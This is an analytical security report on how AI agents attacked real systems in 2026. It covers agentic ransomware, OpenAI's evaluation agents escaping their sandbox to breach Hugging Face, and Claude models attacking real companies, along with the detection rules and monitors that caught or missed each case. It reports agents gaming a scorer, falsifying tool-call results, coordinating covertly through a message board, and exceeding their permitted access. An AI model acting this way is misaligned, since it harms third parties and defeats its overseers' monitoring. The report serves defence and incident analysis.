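Clark writes that the methods are well known and that detections for them already exist. A rule that fires when a web application tries to create a container with full control of its host would work here whether the attacker was a person or an agent. In an earlier report, Clark argues that signatures of known attackers quickly lose their value because an agent writes different commands for every target. The two points can be reconciled if those signatures describe a particular group's habits and the rule describes a technique.

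### JADEPUFFER

The best log evidence of an agent at work comes from a ransomware case that Sysdig published on 1 July. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) is named after the operator, who broke into a Langflow server and then attacked a separate database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the records.

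At 19:34:24 the agent created an administrator account for itself, but its first login failed twelve seconds later. At 19:34:48 it tried a default password and, in the same step, encoded a simpler password of its own using the same method as before. By 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failed login, it had switched to a different encoding method, deleted the faulty account and created a new one with 15 lines of corrected code. It logged in at 19:35:18.

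A person could hardly have diagnosed the problem and written the code in that time. A script could have contained a prepared fallback, but its author would have had to foresee this error and several unrelated ones. When a storage service returned an unexpected format, the next request could read it. When links between tables blocked a deletion, the agent temporarily turned off the check. These corrections are better evidence of an AI agent than the formatting of commands in the marimo case, because each one fits the error before it.

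The login sequence would not have triggered the password-guessing rules described earlier, which have thresholds of five and ten failures. It contained one reported failure, or two if the default password also failed. An alert for new administrator accounts would be more useful, but the agent wrote the account directly into the database, so the application's log may not have recorded its creation.

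Clark's other evidence includes more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why the agent had chosen a target. Judging by the comments, a language model probably wrote the code, but a person could have used one to generate it beforehand. Clark also says that the agent responded sensibly to text planted for it, in sessions weeks apart, but does not give the text or the response.

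Aaron Walton of the security company Expel pointed out that a person had still directed the model, and thought the lost encryption key was an amateur's mistake (quoted in Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Sysdig did not see where the agent got the database server's administrator password, so a person may have supplied it. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on JADEPUFFER notes that most of what is known about the case comes from Sysdig, so outside analysts have little to add on such points.

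The operator returned to the same Langflow server in July. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes an agent that rewrote its tools repeatedly over about five and a half minutes, making most of the corrections less than a minute apart. The server still had the flaw that first let the operator in, which suggests it was a decoy. The new connections came from the address Clark had published in the first report, so a simple match against a list of known addresses would have flagged them.

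## OpenAI's evaluation agents, June and July 2026: alerts that were misread

Clark does not say whether any of the victim's rules fired during the marimo intrusion. OpenAI has published that information about an incident a few weeks later, in which its own agents were the intruders. According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026. Staff traced the first alert to the right agents but let the test continue. By the time OpenAI shut the test down for good on 20 July, agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and taken control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to attack either company.

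### A test that called for hacking

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each of its 898 tasks specifies a program and a vulnerability that the agent must use to break in and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. It confined each agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. Agents had to get software packages from an internal server running Artifactory.

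Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. But the agents rarely gave up, and many looked for other ways to pass. The package server was one of the few things they could reach outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's agents had been misusing the server since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around that time, but OpenAI does not say whether the team told the security staff.

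Most of the attacks in July came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part.

### Three alerts

| Date | What monitoring picked up | How staff interpreted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep inside the research environment | An ExploitGym run was using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
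| 5 July | An alert, after the package server had gone down late on 4 July | Somebody had administrator control of the server | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related API calls by the package server's cloud roles | An ExploitGym run was behaving unexpectedly; staff saw no link to Hugging Face | Staff began stopping the runs that day and found the link on 20 July |

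In a port sweep, a program tries the same port on many machines to find which ones run a particular service. Rules for sweeps usually count how many machines one source contacts within a short time. OpenAI doesn't publish its rule, but the rule fired, and the responders identified the cause correctly.

They apparently missed how far the agents had already got. At 20:15 UTC on 26 June, agents obtained an administrator's token for the package server, and within 22 minutes they had used it to create two administrator accounts. OpenAI mentions no alert about these accounts, and its responders reported finding an unauthorised account only on 5 July. A rule that flagged every new administrator account would have fired twice that evening. Its alerts would also have been harder to explain away than a port sweep, because no ExploitGym task requires an administrator account on OpenAI's own package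 server.

OpenAI does not say what triggered the alert of 5 July. The order of events suggests that it was the outage, which the agents caused by overloading the server. If so, heavy traffic, not a rule about attack techniques, exposed the agents almost nine days after they gained administrator access. This time the responders found the new account, unauthorised package repositories and plugins that let the agents run commands on the server.

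OpenAI treated this mainly as a flaw in a product. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable part of the server, stopped giving new workloads the shared password and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. But when the tests resumed the next day, agents still had impossible tasks and the same reasons to look for a way around them. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server had come online, an agent reached the internet again. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board made of folder names.

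On 5 and 6 July, the people responsible for incident response did not realise that there was a message board or understand what the agents' cooperation meant, although the responders to the first alert had identified the board eight days earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists deleting the messages as part of the July clean-up, but staff may have wiped the server without reading them. Either way, the first responders' findings do not seem to have reached the people who decided whether the tests could restart.

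OpenAI mentions no alert of its own between 8 and 18 July, a period that includes the days when agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 on 19 July. It concerned the package server's cloud roles, which are sets of permissions that software uses. A package server mostly fetches and stores files, so a burst of identity and permission requests would stand out against almost any baseline. A rule that flags such a burst makes no assumption about human speed or working hours.

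Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from the cloud store where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its security-monitoring tool. They also took full control of a host machine. OpenAI does not say how the responders spent those hours. The delay was more than eleven times CrowdStrike's average breakout time for 2025.

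The link to Hugging Face came from matching indicators. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. While responding to its own breach, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

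### Why the first alert seemed harmless

A port sweep from an accountant's laptop is alarming because nothing in an accountant's job requires one. Signs of hacking are normal on a machine that runs hacking tests, so an analyst who knows the machine's declared purpose has an innocent explanation for an alert before investigating it.

Suppose ExploitGym sets off 500 alerts for attack techniques in a month, and in 499 of them an agent is attacking its assigned target. An analyst who closes every alert is right 99.8% of the time. If one in ten such alerts from the accounts department comes from an intruder, closing them all is much worse, even though the rule and the log entries may be identical. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't publish its own.

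The explanation fitted the sweep less well than it might have seemed to. ExploitGym gives each agent one target in a separate container, so an agent that does the task as intended has little reason to search for other machines. A rule could check for this:

```
Source:     a sandbox running an ExploitGym task
Condition:  a connection to any machine except the task's
            assigned target and the package server
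Action:     raise an alert
```

In the example, this rule does not fire on the 499 expected attacks, but it does fire on the remaining one if that agent connects directly to another machine. It would miss an attack routed through the package server, which the responders described as a network pivot, a machine through which an intruder reaches others. If the sweep came from the server, the sandbox would have contacted only the server, which the rule permits. Detecting this takes a second rule that fires when the package server connects to anything other than its usual sources of packages.

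Better rules would not necessarily have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders already knew about the message board and the pivot, neither of which was part of the test. OpenAI does not report why the on-call staff decided as they did. They may have seen the sweep as a test that had got slightly out of hand in an environment built for hacking. OpenAI now plans to clarify who can decide to pause a research run, which suggests that the staff may also have doubted their authority to stop one.

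OpenAI's new procedure addresses both possibilities. When its monitoring pages staff about a severe alert and they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the activity continued by default. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents. Under that policy, staff would have had to escalate the message board however they interpreted the port sweep.

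### The agents behind the alerts

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents seem to have wanted information about ExploitGym's automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

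The investigators' evidence covers mostly 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's detection and response were outside their remit, so the timeline of alerts comes only from OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them, since it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The 1,200 and 700 are estimates, but the agents' messages survive, and Wijk and colleagues could trace most of them to individual transcripts.

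A rule that counted activity by credential would have caught the burst in the marimo case, but it probably would not have helped here. By 8 July OpenAI had stopped giving agents the shared password for the package server, and the new board used a part of the server that, according to Willison, required no login.

Counting activity on the server as a whole looks more promising. The part of the server that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million belonged to the board, many of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. On a first inspection, fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of a package server. Comparing the number of new folders each day with a baseline could have revealed this, if the baseline was old enough. Agents had been writing files to the previous version of the server since at least 20 April, so a baseline built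 in June would have included some of the misuse as normal.

Transcripts also need checking against other records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts investigators examined contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while a hidden process substituted another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than security staff.

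OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems inconsistent with the falsified results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors read a separate record. An organisation that relies on transcripts would be safer keeping a second log on a machine the agent cannot control.

### Other agents that left their tests

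Anthropic also had incidents, and alerts revealed hardly any of them. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes one from the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox during a test in which it had been told to try. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

Anthropic found the other incidents by searching for them after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

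In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to several hundred rows of its production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

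The earliest of these incidents took place in April, so they went unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Claude had used basic methods that existing rules are supposed to catch, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic doesn't say what monitoring the victims had, so it is unclear whether their rules missed the agent or they had no rules. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour.

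A very simple rule might have alerted Anthropic by flagging any connection to a public address from a machine that should have no internet access. Anthropic later ran a similar search on about 481 million stored transcripts, looking for signs of internet access such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the three known incidents and one more that Anthropic had already discovered in August, but nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the search flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each relevant run. The rule should raise far fewer false alarms on live network traffic, because a transcript can mention a web address without anything connecting to it.

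The fourth incident happened in January. Anthropic missed it in July because its search left out some transcripts of tests that turned out to have internet access. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, tried eight times to quit the impossible task, and then attacked somebody else's machine. Repeated attempts to quit would be unusual and easy to log.

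The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded to an alert much faster than OpenAI had. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

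AISI's staff could have accepted the same innocent explanation as OpenAI's staff, because they were also testing hacking skills and had deliberately given the agents internet access. But they had found an attack on a real project, which is much harder to dismiss than a port sweep on an internal network. They could also draw on OpenAI's disclosure from a week earlier. The alert came late, since the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI attributes the delay to having only general security monitoring, with nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

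### Monitors tested afterwards

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI has since run this reviewer on some of the transcripts from the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

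This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real job. OpenAI chose transcripts it already knew contained attacks, and does not say how many it used or how often the reviewer flags harmless work. In ExploitGym, a reviewer would also have to distinguish the attacks that the task requires from the ones it forbids. OpenAI reports that its safeguards against hacking would have flagged agents' responses in ExploitGym as unsafe, but they might also flag an agent that was following the rules. The on-call team would then have the same reason to discount the flags as it had on 27 June.

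OpenAI also says that its present system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That system might distinguish the two kinds of attack better, since agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task. However, OpenAI revised it after the incident, when it already knew what to look for. A page only helps if somebody acts on it, so the new 30-minute rule may matter as much as the monitor.

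Anthropic ran similar tests on its three July cases. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. Separate monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness missed the PyPI attack. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that the attack was doing no real harm.

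In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, partly because Claude had said, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. By September the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the task with stronger hints that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually carried on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning should therefore check any claim of a simulation against network records, which in this case would have shown connections to the real PyPI.

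## The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026: what the victim's logs showed

OpenAI's staff received alerts about their own agents and let the test continue. At Hugging Face, which those agents broke into next, monitoring software linked the signs of an attack but did not page anyone. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before OpenAI said the agents were its own. A much longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July.

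### Five days of actions

The technical account covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face sorted them into about 6,280 groups of related actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary, gives the count for each day:

| Day | Actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
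| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Quiet reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Taking control of Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Most of this record came from the server the agents worked from, not from Hugging Face's own logs. It was a code-testing server that a third party had left open to the internet. According to Hugging Face's summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server while stopping the attack, then matched the commands with their own records. The 17,600 actions are therefore mostly attempts recorded on the attacking side, and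 a SIEM at Hugging Face would have recorded only those that reached its systems.

Hugging Face says, in a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. Counting back from the last action gives a start early on 11 July, the same day METR (2026) gives for the beginning of the attack. The agents took 12,699 actions from 11 to 13 July, or 72% of the total. The share that touched Hugging Face's systems is probably smaller, because the agents also used the outside server on those days to prepare tools and read results.

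SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) provides a partial outside check on this account. It describes a threat intelligence team's automated catalogue of 544 objects that the agents left in two public Hugging Face repositories. The uploads ran from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, which overlaps with the hours in which Hugging Face reports that the agents took over its servers. The catalogue covers less than a tenth of the campaign's 108 hours.

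Most of the AI agent's actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Only 56, about 0.3%, copied data out, according to *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale, 2026), written for the security-testing company SecureLayer7. An analyst who read 100 actions picked at random would have about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of those 56.

The speed was less extraordinary than the total suggests. On the busiest day the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds between them. A person can type at that pace, though not for 24 hours. The agents took about 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator control of several Kubernetes clusters, which is not obviously faster than a skilled person. CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for criminals is not directly comparable because it measures only the first move to another system. Some individual steps were clearly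 faster than a person. Hatagale reports that the agents gained administrator rights over two clusters within one second, though any script with the right credential could have done the same.

### How the alarm was raised, and why nobody heard it

Hugging Face's monitoring looks for departures from normal activity, and a language model then sorts the resulting signals. The company says it detected the intrusion by correlating signals, which means looking for several weak ones that belong together.

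An invented example shows why combining weak rules helps. A company monitors 1,000 data-processing machines with three rules. One fires when a machine reads a stored credential, another when it checks what its account is allowed to do, and the third when it contacts a file-sharing site. Each rule fires on 20 machines a day for harmless reasons, so analysts get 60 alerts a day and soon stop reading them. If the harmless causes are unrelated, the chance that a given machine sets off all three in a day is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. Across 1,000 machines, that should happen about once every 125 days, so an alert that requires all three is worth waking an analyst for.

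Harmless causes are often related, however. A new version of the company's software might make hundreds of machines do all three things on the same afternoon. The attacker may also spread the steps over several systems. At Hugging Face the agents went from a worker (a program that processes users' datasets) to the machine underneath it, then to cloud accounts and other clusters. Cardiet (2026), writing for the security vendor Vectra AI in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, points out that no single kind of log recorded the whole route. A rule that groups alerts by machine would have covered only parts of it. A language model can in principle connect a credential stolen on one machine with a login on another, although Hugging Face does not explain how its system did so.

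Few organisations look at weak signals. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) cites a vendor's study of 25 million alerts, in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts that security software had rated low-severity or informational. The average organisation in the study received about 450,000 alerts a year, or more than 1,200 a day.

ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the technical account, says that Hugging Face's AI security agent correlated the signals but underestimated how critical they were and did not alert the on-call team, which delayed the response. Hatagale agrees, calling the failure "an escalation bug, not a blind spot". noze says instead that correlation was missing, but this is probably a misreading, since Hugging Face itself credits correlation with exposing the attack.

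The length of the delay is unclear because neither the disclosure nor the accounts by ZenML and Hatagale give the time of the alert or the time when a responder first saw it. The delay must have been shorter than the two and a half days that the agents spent inside. The attack ran through a weekend and ended on a Monday, which is consistent with an alert that waited until somebody started work, but the published times do not establish that.

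The time of the alert matters as much as the length of the delay. The agents obtained administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43 on Saturday. A prompt page might have prevented that if the system had connected the signals by Saturday afternoon, but could only have shortened what followed if it connected them on Sunday.

Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". This would not help if the software again rated the signals too low. ZenML lists a second change that deals with that problem better. Certain behaviours now always raise a critical alert, so their severity no longer depends on a model's rating. The company also added a tool that flags access tokens used from unexpected places. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced its credentials, rebuilt the compromised clusters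 and gave each cluster its own administrator credential. Previously, one shared credential had opened several clusters.

### Signs of an agent

Hugging Face's responders noticed several habits that seemed unlike a careful human intruder's. Elastic (2026) lists them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists them more briefly in its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which had input from the responders. Much of the evidence for these habits was in the logs from the outside server, which a victim would not normally have. The same habits can appear in a victim's own logs, but each has other explanations.

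**Repeating actions that had already succeeded.** Each machine's command log would show the same command twice within seconds, and the Kubernetes audit log, which records requests to the system that manages the containers, would show duplicate requests. Elastic suggests that the agent had lost track of its work, or that several agents were working in parallel. Parallel work seems at least as likely, since Redwood Research puts the number of agents in the attack at 700, and two agents running the same command once would look like one agent running it twice. The agents' sandboxes were also short-lived, and each new one had to set up its tools again. Ordinary software repeats itself too, for instance when it retries a request because the reply was lost on the network.

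Skilled steps followed by malformed commands would show up in the command log if it kept the full text of each command, and failed requests would appear as errors in the audit logs of the cluster and the cloud provider. Experts do not usually break into a server and then get the syntax of a simple command wrong, but beginners using someone else's attack tool do, because the tool handles the break-in and they have to type the next commands themselves.

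Elastic's example of a path no person would choose is the agents' use of Hugging Face's production servers to work on benchmark tasks. Command logs would show the programs the agents ran, and resource monitoring might show the load. But whether a path is sensible depends on what the intruder wants. This one would be strange for a data thief but was fairly reasonable for agents trying to pass ExploitGym. Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on hijacked servers also use them for work unrelated to the victim.

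**Benchmark names in searches.** Hugging Face logs searches on its platform, and the agents' searches included the names of ExploitGym and its tasks. These names are the best clue to what the agents were trying to do, but they would make a poor alert at Hugging Face, where researchers look for benchmarks every day. Such a search would stand out more at a bank, but an agent attacking a bank for money would have no reason to mention a benchmark.

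The agents encrypted much of what they stored and sent, but left the key in their own logs. Investigators used the key to recover about four times as many stolen secrets as a plain text search had found. An exposed key is weak evidence that the attacker was an agent, because human attackers are careless with keys too, and a simple malicious program often has to carry its key to read its own data.

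Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the agents scattered code from hacking exercises across the company's systems, and that it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders often could not tell whether they had found exercise code or a real rootkit, so they rebuilt the affected systems whenever they were in doubt. A co-author of the post-mortem, writing for the SANS Institute, recommends rebuilding whenever there is doubt, because an investigator may otherwise spend time reconstructing an attack path that the agent had hallucinated.

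Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the technical account, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to the cloud provider was a "dry run", which tests whether an action would work without carrying it out. Cloud audit logs normally record such requests, and a machine that processes datasets has little reason to make them, so a burst of them from one would be a good reason to investigate. It wouldn't show that an AI agent was responsible, because cautious administrators and human intruders use dry runs too.

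Elastic advises using the responders' observations as context for other alerts, not as sufficient grounds for blocking activity. That seems right, especially since another agent might behave differently. *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, the SANS Institute's report on a panel discussion, says the agents were loud and repetitive because nobody had told them to be stealthy. Joshua Wright, who teaches for SANS, added that accounts of the agents' clumsiness will become training data for later models.

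### Rules that already existed

Elastic went through the intrusion stage by stage and matched it with detection rules that it already offered. The list is long, and this table gives a selection:

| Stage | What the agents did | What Elastic's existing rules look for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Uploaded datasets that made a worker reveal its own files, and later run code | A web server that starts a command shell or a download program |
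| Collecting credentials | Read passwords and tokens available to the worker | A process that gathers secrets from its settings; a container that reads a service account's token |
| Using credentials | Checked what the stolen accounts could do, read more secrets, took over host machines | Rapid reads of many Kubernetes secrets; unusual permission checks; a new privileged container |
| Moving through the network | Joined the company's private network with a stolen key | Possible tunnelling through the private network's client software |
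| Command and control | Exchanged orders and results through public websites | Connections to file-sharing and hosting services |

Hardly any of these rules assume a human intruder. A rule like the one for new privileged containers, which have extensive control of their host machine, would also have worked in the second marimo intrusion. According to noze, the agents created such a container at 19:53 on Saturday, almost three hours before they obtained administrator rights over several clusters. A rule that paged the on-call team when this happened could have given responders time to step in. It would need exceptions for the storage and monitoring software that legitimately runs such containers.

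The mapping has gaps that are not obvious from Elastic's table of rules. The agents first succeeded by making the worker return the contents of its own files, which did not require starting a new program. A rule that triggers only when the worker starts a shell would have missed that step and, at best, caught the later one. Several other rules look for an AI tool on the monitored machine, such as one that opens sensitive files. These rules probably would not have matched, because the agents were not running on Hugging Face's workers but sending commands to them from elsewhere. Some of the agents' messages also travelled through datasets on Hugging Face itself, where uploads are routine.

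Hatagale reports 181 device enrolments in the private network over the campaign, while noze takes 181 to be the number of devices that the agents could reach. If Hatagale is right, a rule that counted new devices for each key should have fired easily. But noze adds that the stolen key was for automated build jobs, which may routinely enrol a new temporary machine for each job, so 181 enrolments with that key might be normal on a busy day. The company with 40 web servers and one access key in the marimo example had the same difficulty.

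Elastic sells these rules, and chose them after Hugging Face had published what the agents did. It also replayed the attack through its alert-correlation product, using public reports and mock data. The replay is a demonstration rather than a test, because Elastic does not say how much ordinary activity the mock data contained, and it is easy to write a rule that catches every attack if false positives do not matter. Elastic does not claim to cover everything the agents tried or to reproduce what Hugging Face's systems recorded.

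Hatagale suggests a better test, in which defenders replay the recorded actions against their own controls and note which action first sets off an alert and whether the same control also fires on a legitimate dataset job. By the daily counts, action 4,000 came on Friday, probably before the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, and action 11,000 came on Saturday. Hugging Face's count should start with the first action that reached its systems, since its rules could not have fired on anything earlier.

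The intrusion itself provides stronger evidence. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals during the attack, including the SIEM and the software that monitors running programs. It is unclear which rules were involved or how many signals came from baselines. But existing detection did notice the agents, and the worst failure came afterwards, in deciding how serious the signals were.

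This supports the view in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the speed and autonomy were new but the techniques were not. Wright reached a similar conclusion on the SANS panel. Hugging Face agrees that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance partly disagreed, calling swarming, in which many agents attack everything at once, a new behaviour. Hugging Face likewise argues that the number of actions changes the defenders' job, because the successful path was lost among thousands of failures.

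Both positions can be right, since one is about what the rules have to recognise and the other about how much the analysts have to read. The volume clearly made the investigation harder, but it may not have caused the missed page. A single human intruder who set off the same few weak signals on a Saturday might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models hosted by their providers. This required sending them large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to both noze and Hatagale, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and their safeguards treated analysing an exploit much like launching one.

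The safeguards could not easily tell investigators from attackers, because an investigator who asks a model to decode a malicious program sends the same text as an attacker who wants to repair it. Taking the user's word does not solve this, since the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as security testers.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. It used a compressed version that Nvidia prepared. The model worked out how the agents had encoded their data, found the key the agents had left in their logs, and helped build a tool for browsing the 17,600 actions. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own servers, the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in it did not go to another company.

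Accounts differ on how much time AI saved in reconstructing the intrusion. Hugging Face says it did days of work in hours. Cardiet puts the reconstruction at about one hour, while the SANS panel's report says that rebuilding the timelines took about a day, compared with three or four days without AI. Some of the difference may come from what each counts as the reconstruction. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer at SANS, who had met similar refusals in his own testing, pointed out that investigators can still do the work by hand, as they did before these models existed.

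SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable hacking models only to users approved through special programmes. Cardiet reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the incident, giving the company access to models with weaker safety filters for legitimate security work. An organisation would need to get this approval before an attack and check that the model accepts real malicious code. During the break-in, it would also have to be willing to send its own stolen passwords to the provider, or first remove them from thousands of log entries.

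## Harmless coding agents that set off rules written for attackers

Most agents on company computers are there to write software, and their work sometimes sets off the same rules as the intrusions above.

### One week on Windows computers

*When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, covers seven days in June 2026. Sophos counted which of its behaviour rules fired on programs that AI coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, had started on customers' Windows computers. Some of the rules block what they detect, while silent rules only record it.

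| Rules | Category | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Credential access: getting at stored passwords, keys or login cookies | 56.2% |
| Blocking | Execution: running code by methods that attackers favour | 28.8% |
| Blocking | "Disrupt": extra blocking during a suspected live attack | 4.1% |
| Silent | Evasion: hiding activity from security software | 38.5% |
| Silent | Command and control | 34.0% |
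| Silent | Execution | 11.1% |

The share for command and control is understandable because an agent, like a program under an intruder's remote control, gets its next action from a distant server and carries it out.

The percentages are shares of machines, not alerts. A laptop where an agent set off a rule 500 times counts once, so one very busy agent can't dominate the results. Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines, but it was probably small. Counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 give exactly the three shares for blocking rules, and the shares for the four credential rules fit 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Larger counts could produce the same percentages, but that would be quite a coincidence.

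The study also doesn't report how many agents set off no rules. The 73 machines that hit a blocking rule that week could be most of the machines running agents, which would make it hard for developers to work, or fewer than one in a thousand. Sophos writes that the shift "is not large yet" and calls its study a "first-pass, short signal dump", which suggests the share was closer to the low end.

The "Disrupt" category comes from the Adaptive Attack Protection feature. According to Sophos, it switches on when the software detects a "hands-on-keyboard" attack, then blocks usually harmless actions that attackers often abuse. During the week it blocked unfamiliar programs that agents were trying to run, and none of those Sophos examined appeared malicious. A defence meant for a live human intruder was therefore active on machines running agents, although Sophos doesn't say whether the agents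 had triggered it.

### A browser skill and a second download tool

The credential-access rule that fired most often accounted for 42.6% of hits in that category. It fires when a program decrypts data stored by a web browser. Windows encrypts this data with a key tied to the user's account, so a thief who copies the file cannot read it. But a program running as that user can use Windows to decrypt it, as password-stealing programs do.

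So does GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. One skill lets the agent operate a browser, presumably including sites where the user is already logged in. In Sophos's example, Claude Code started a command shell, the shell started the skill's program, and that program started another, which ran PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. PowerShell then tried to use Windows to decrypt the browser data, and the rule blocked it.

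Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless and says the rule was right to fire. Both judgments seem correct. The rule describes an act that did take place, and it differed from an attack only in its purpose, which the log doesn't record.

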